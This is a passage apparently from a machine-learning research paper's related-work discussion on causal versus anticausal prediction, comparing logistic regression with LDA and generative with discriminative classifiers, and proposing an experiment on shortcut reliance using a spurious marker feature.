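A theoretical result links the two classifiers in the Gaussian experiment, logistic regression and LDA, to causal direction. Garrido Mejia, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Causal vs. Anticausal merging of predictors*, study how to combine two continuous features to predict a binary label. They use a causal version of the maximum-entropy principle, which adds as few assumptions as possible to the statistics already known. If those statistics include the joint distribution of every pair of variables, the result is logistic regression when the features cause the label and LDA when the label causes the features.

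This is a reason to prefer LDA for anticausal data, but it does not make LDA robust. In Li and colleagues' artificial data, the label always generates the features, yet LDA still did worse than logistic regression when the core feature became noisy or the irrelevant features became less noisy. Causal direction stayed the same throughout, so it cannot explain which classifier did better.

Other researchers have varied the causal direction. *Discriminative and Generative Models in Causal and Anticausal Settings* (Blöbaum, Shimizu and Washio, 2015) considers both model type and causal direction. Blöbaum's later doctoral thesis, *Study on Asymmetries in Causal and Anticausal Predictions* (Bloebaum, 2019), uses causal direction to explain why generative and discriminative classifiers perform differently. It also proves that, for nearly noiseless non-linear relationships, predicting an effect from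 its cause has a smaller expected error than predicting the cause from the effect. These results concern accuracy, and a classifier can be accurate on familiar data while relying heavily on a shortcut. Schölkopf and colleagues and Jin and colleagues also ran experiments comparing causal with anticausal tasks, but they measured the value of extra data, not the use of nuisance factors.

An experiment to test the causal account would have to vary the causal direction while keeping the training objective, the network and the strength of the shortcut the same. Running it with both a discriminative and a generative objective would show whether the generative advantage depends on direction. Jin and colleagues' enciphered sentences could be adapted for this, since the researchers decided which side was the cause. They could add a meaningless marker that matches the label in 90% of training examples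 and 10% of test examples, and compare how far each classifier's accuracy falls.
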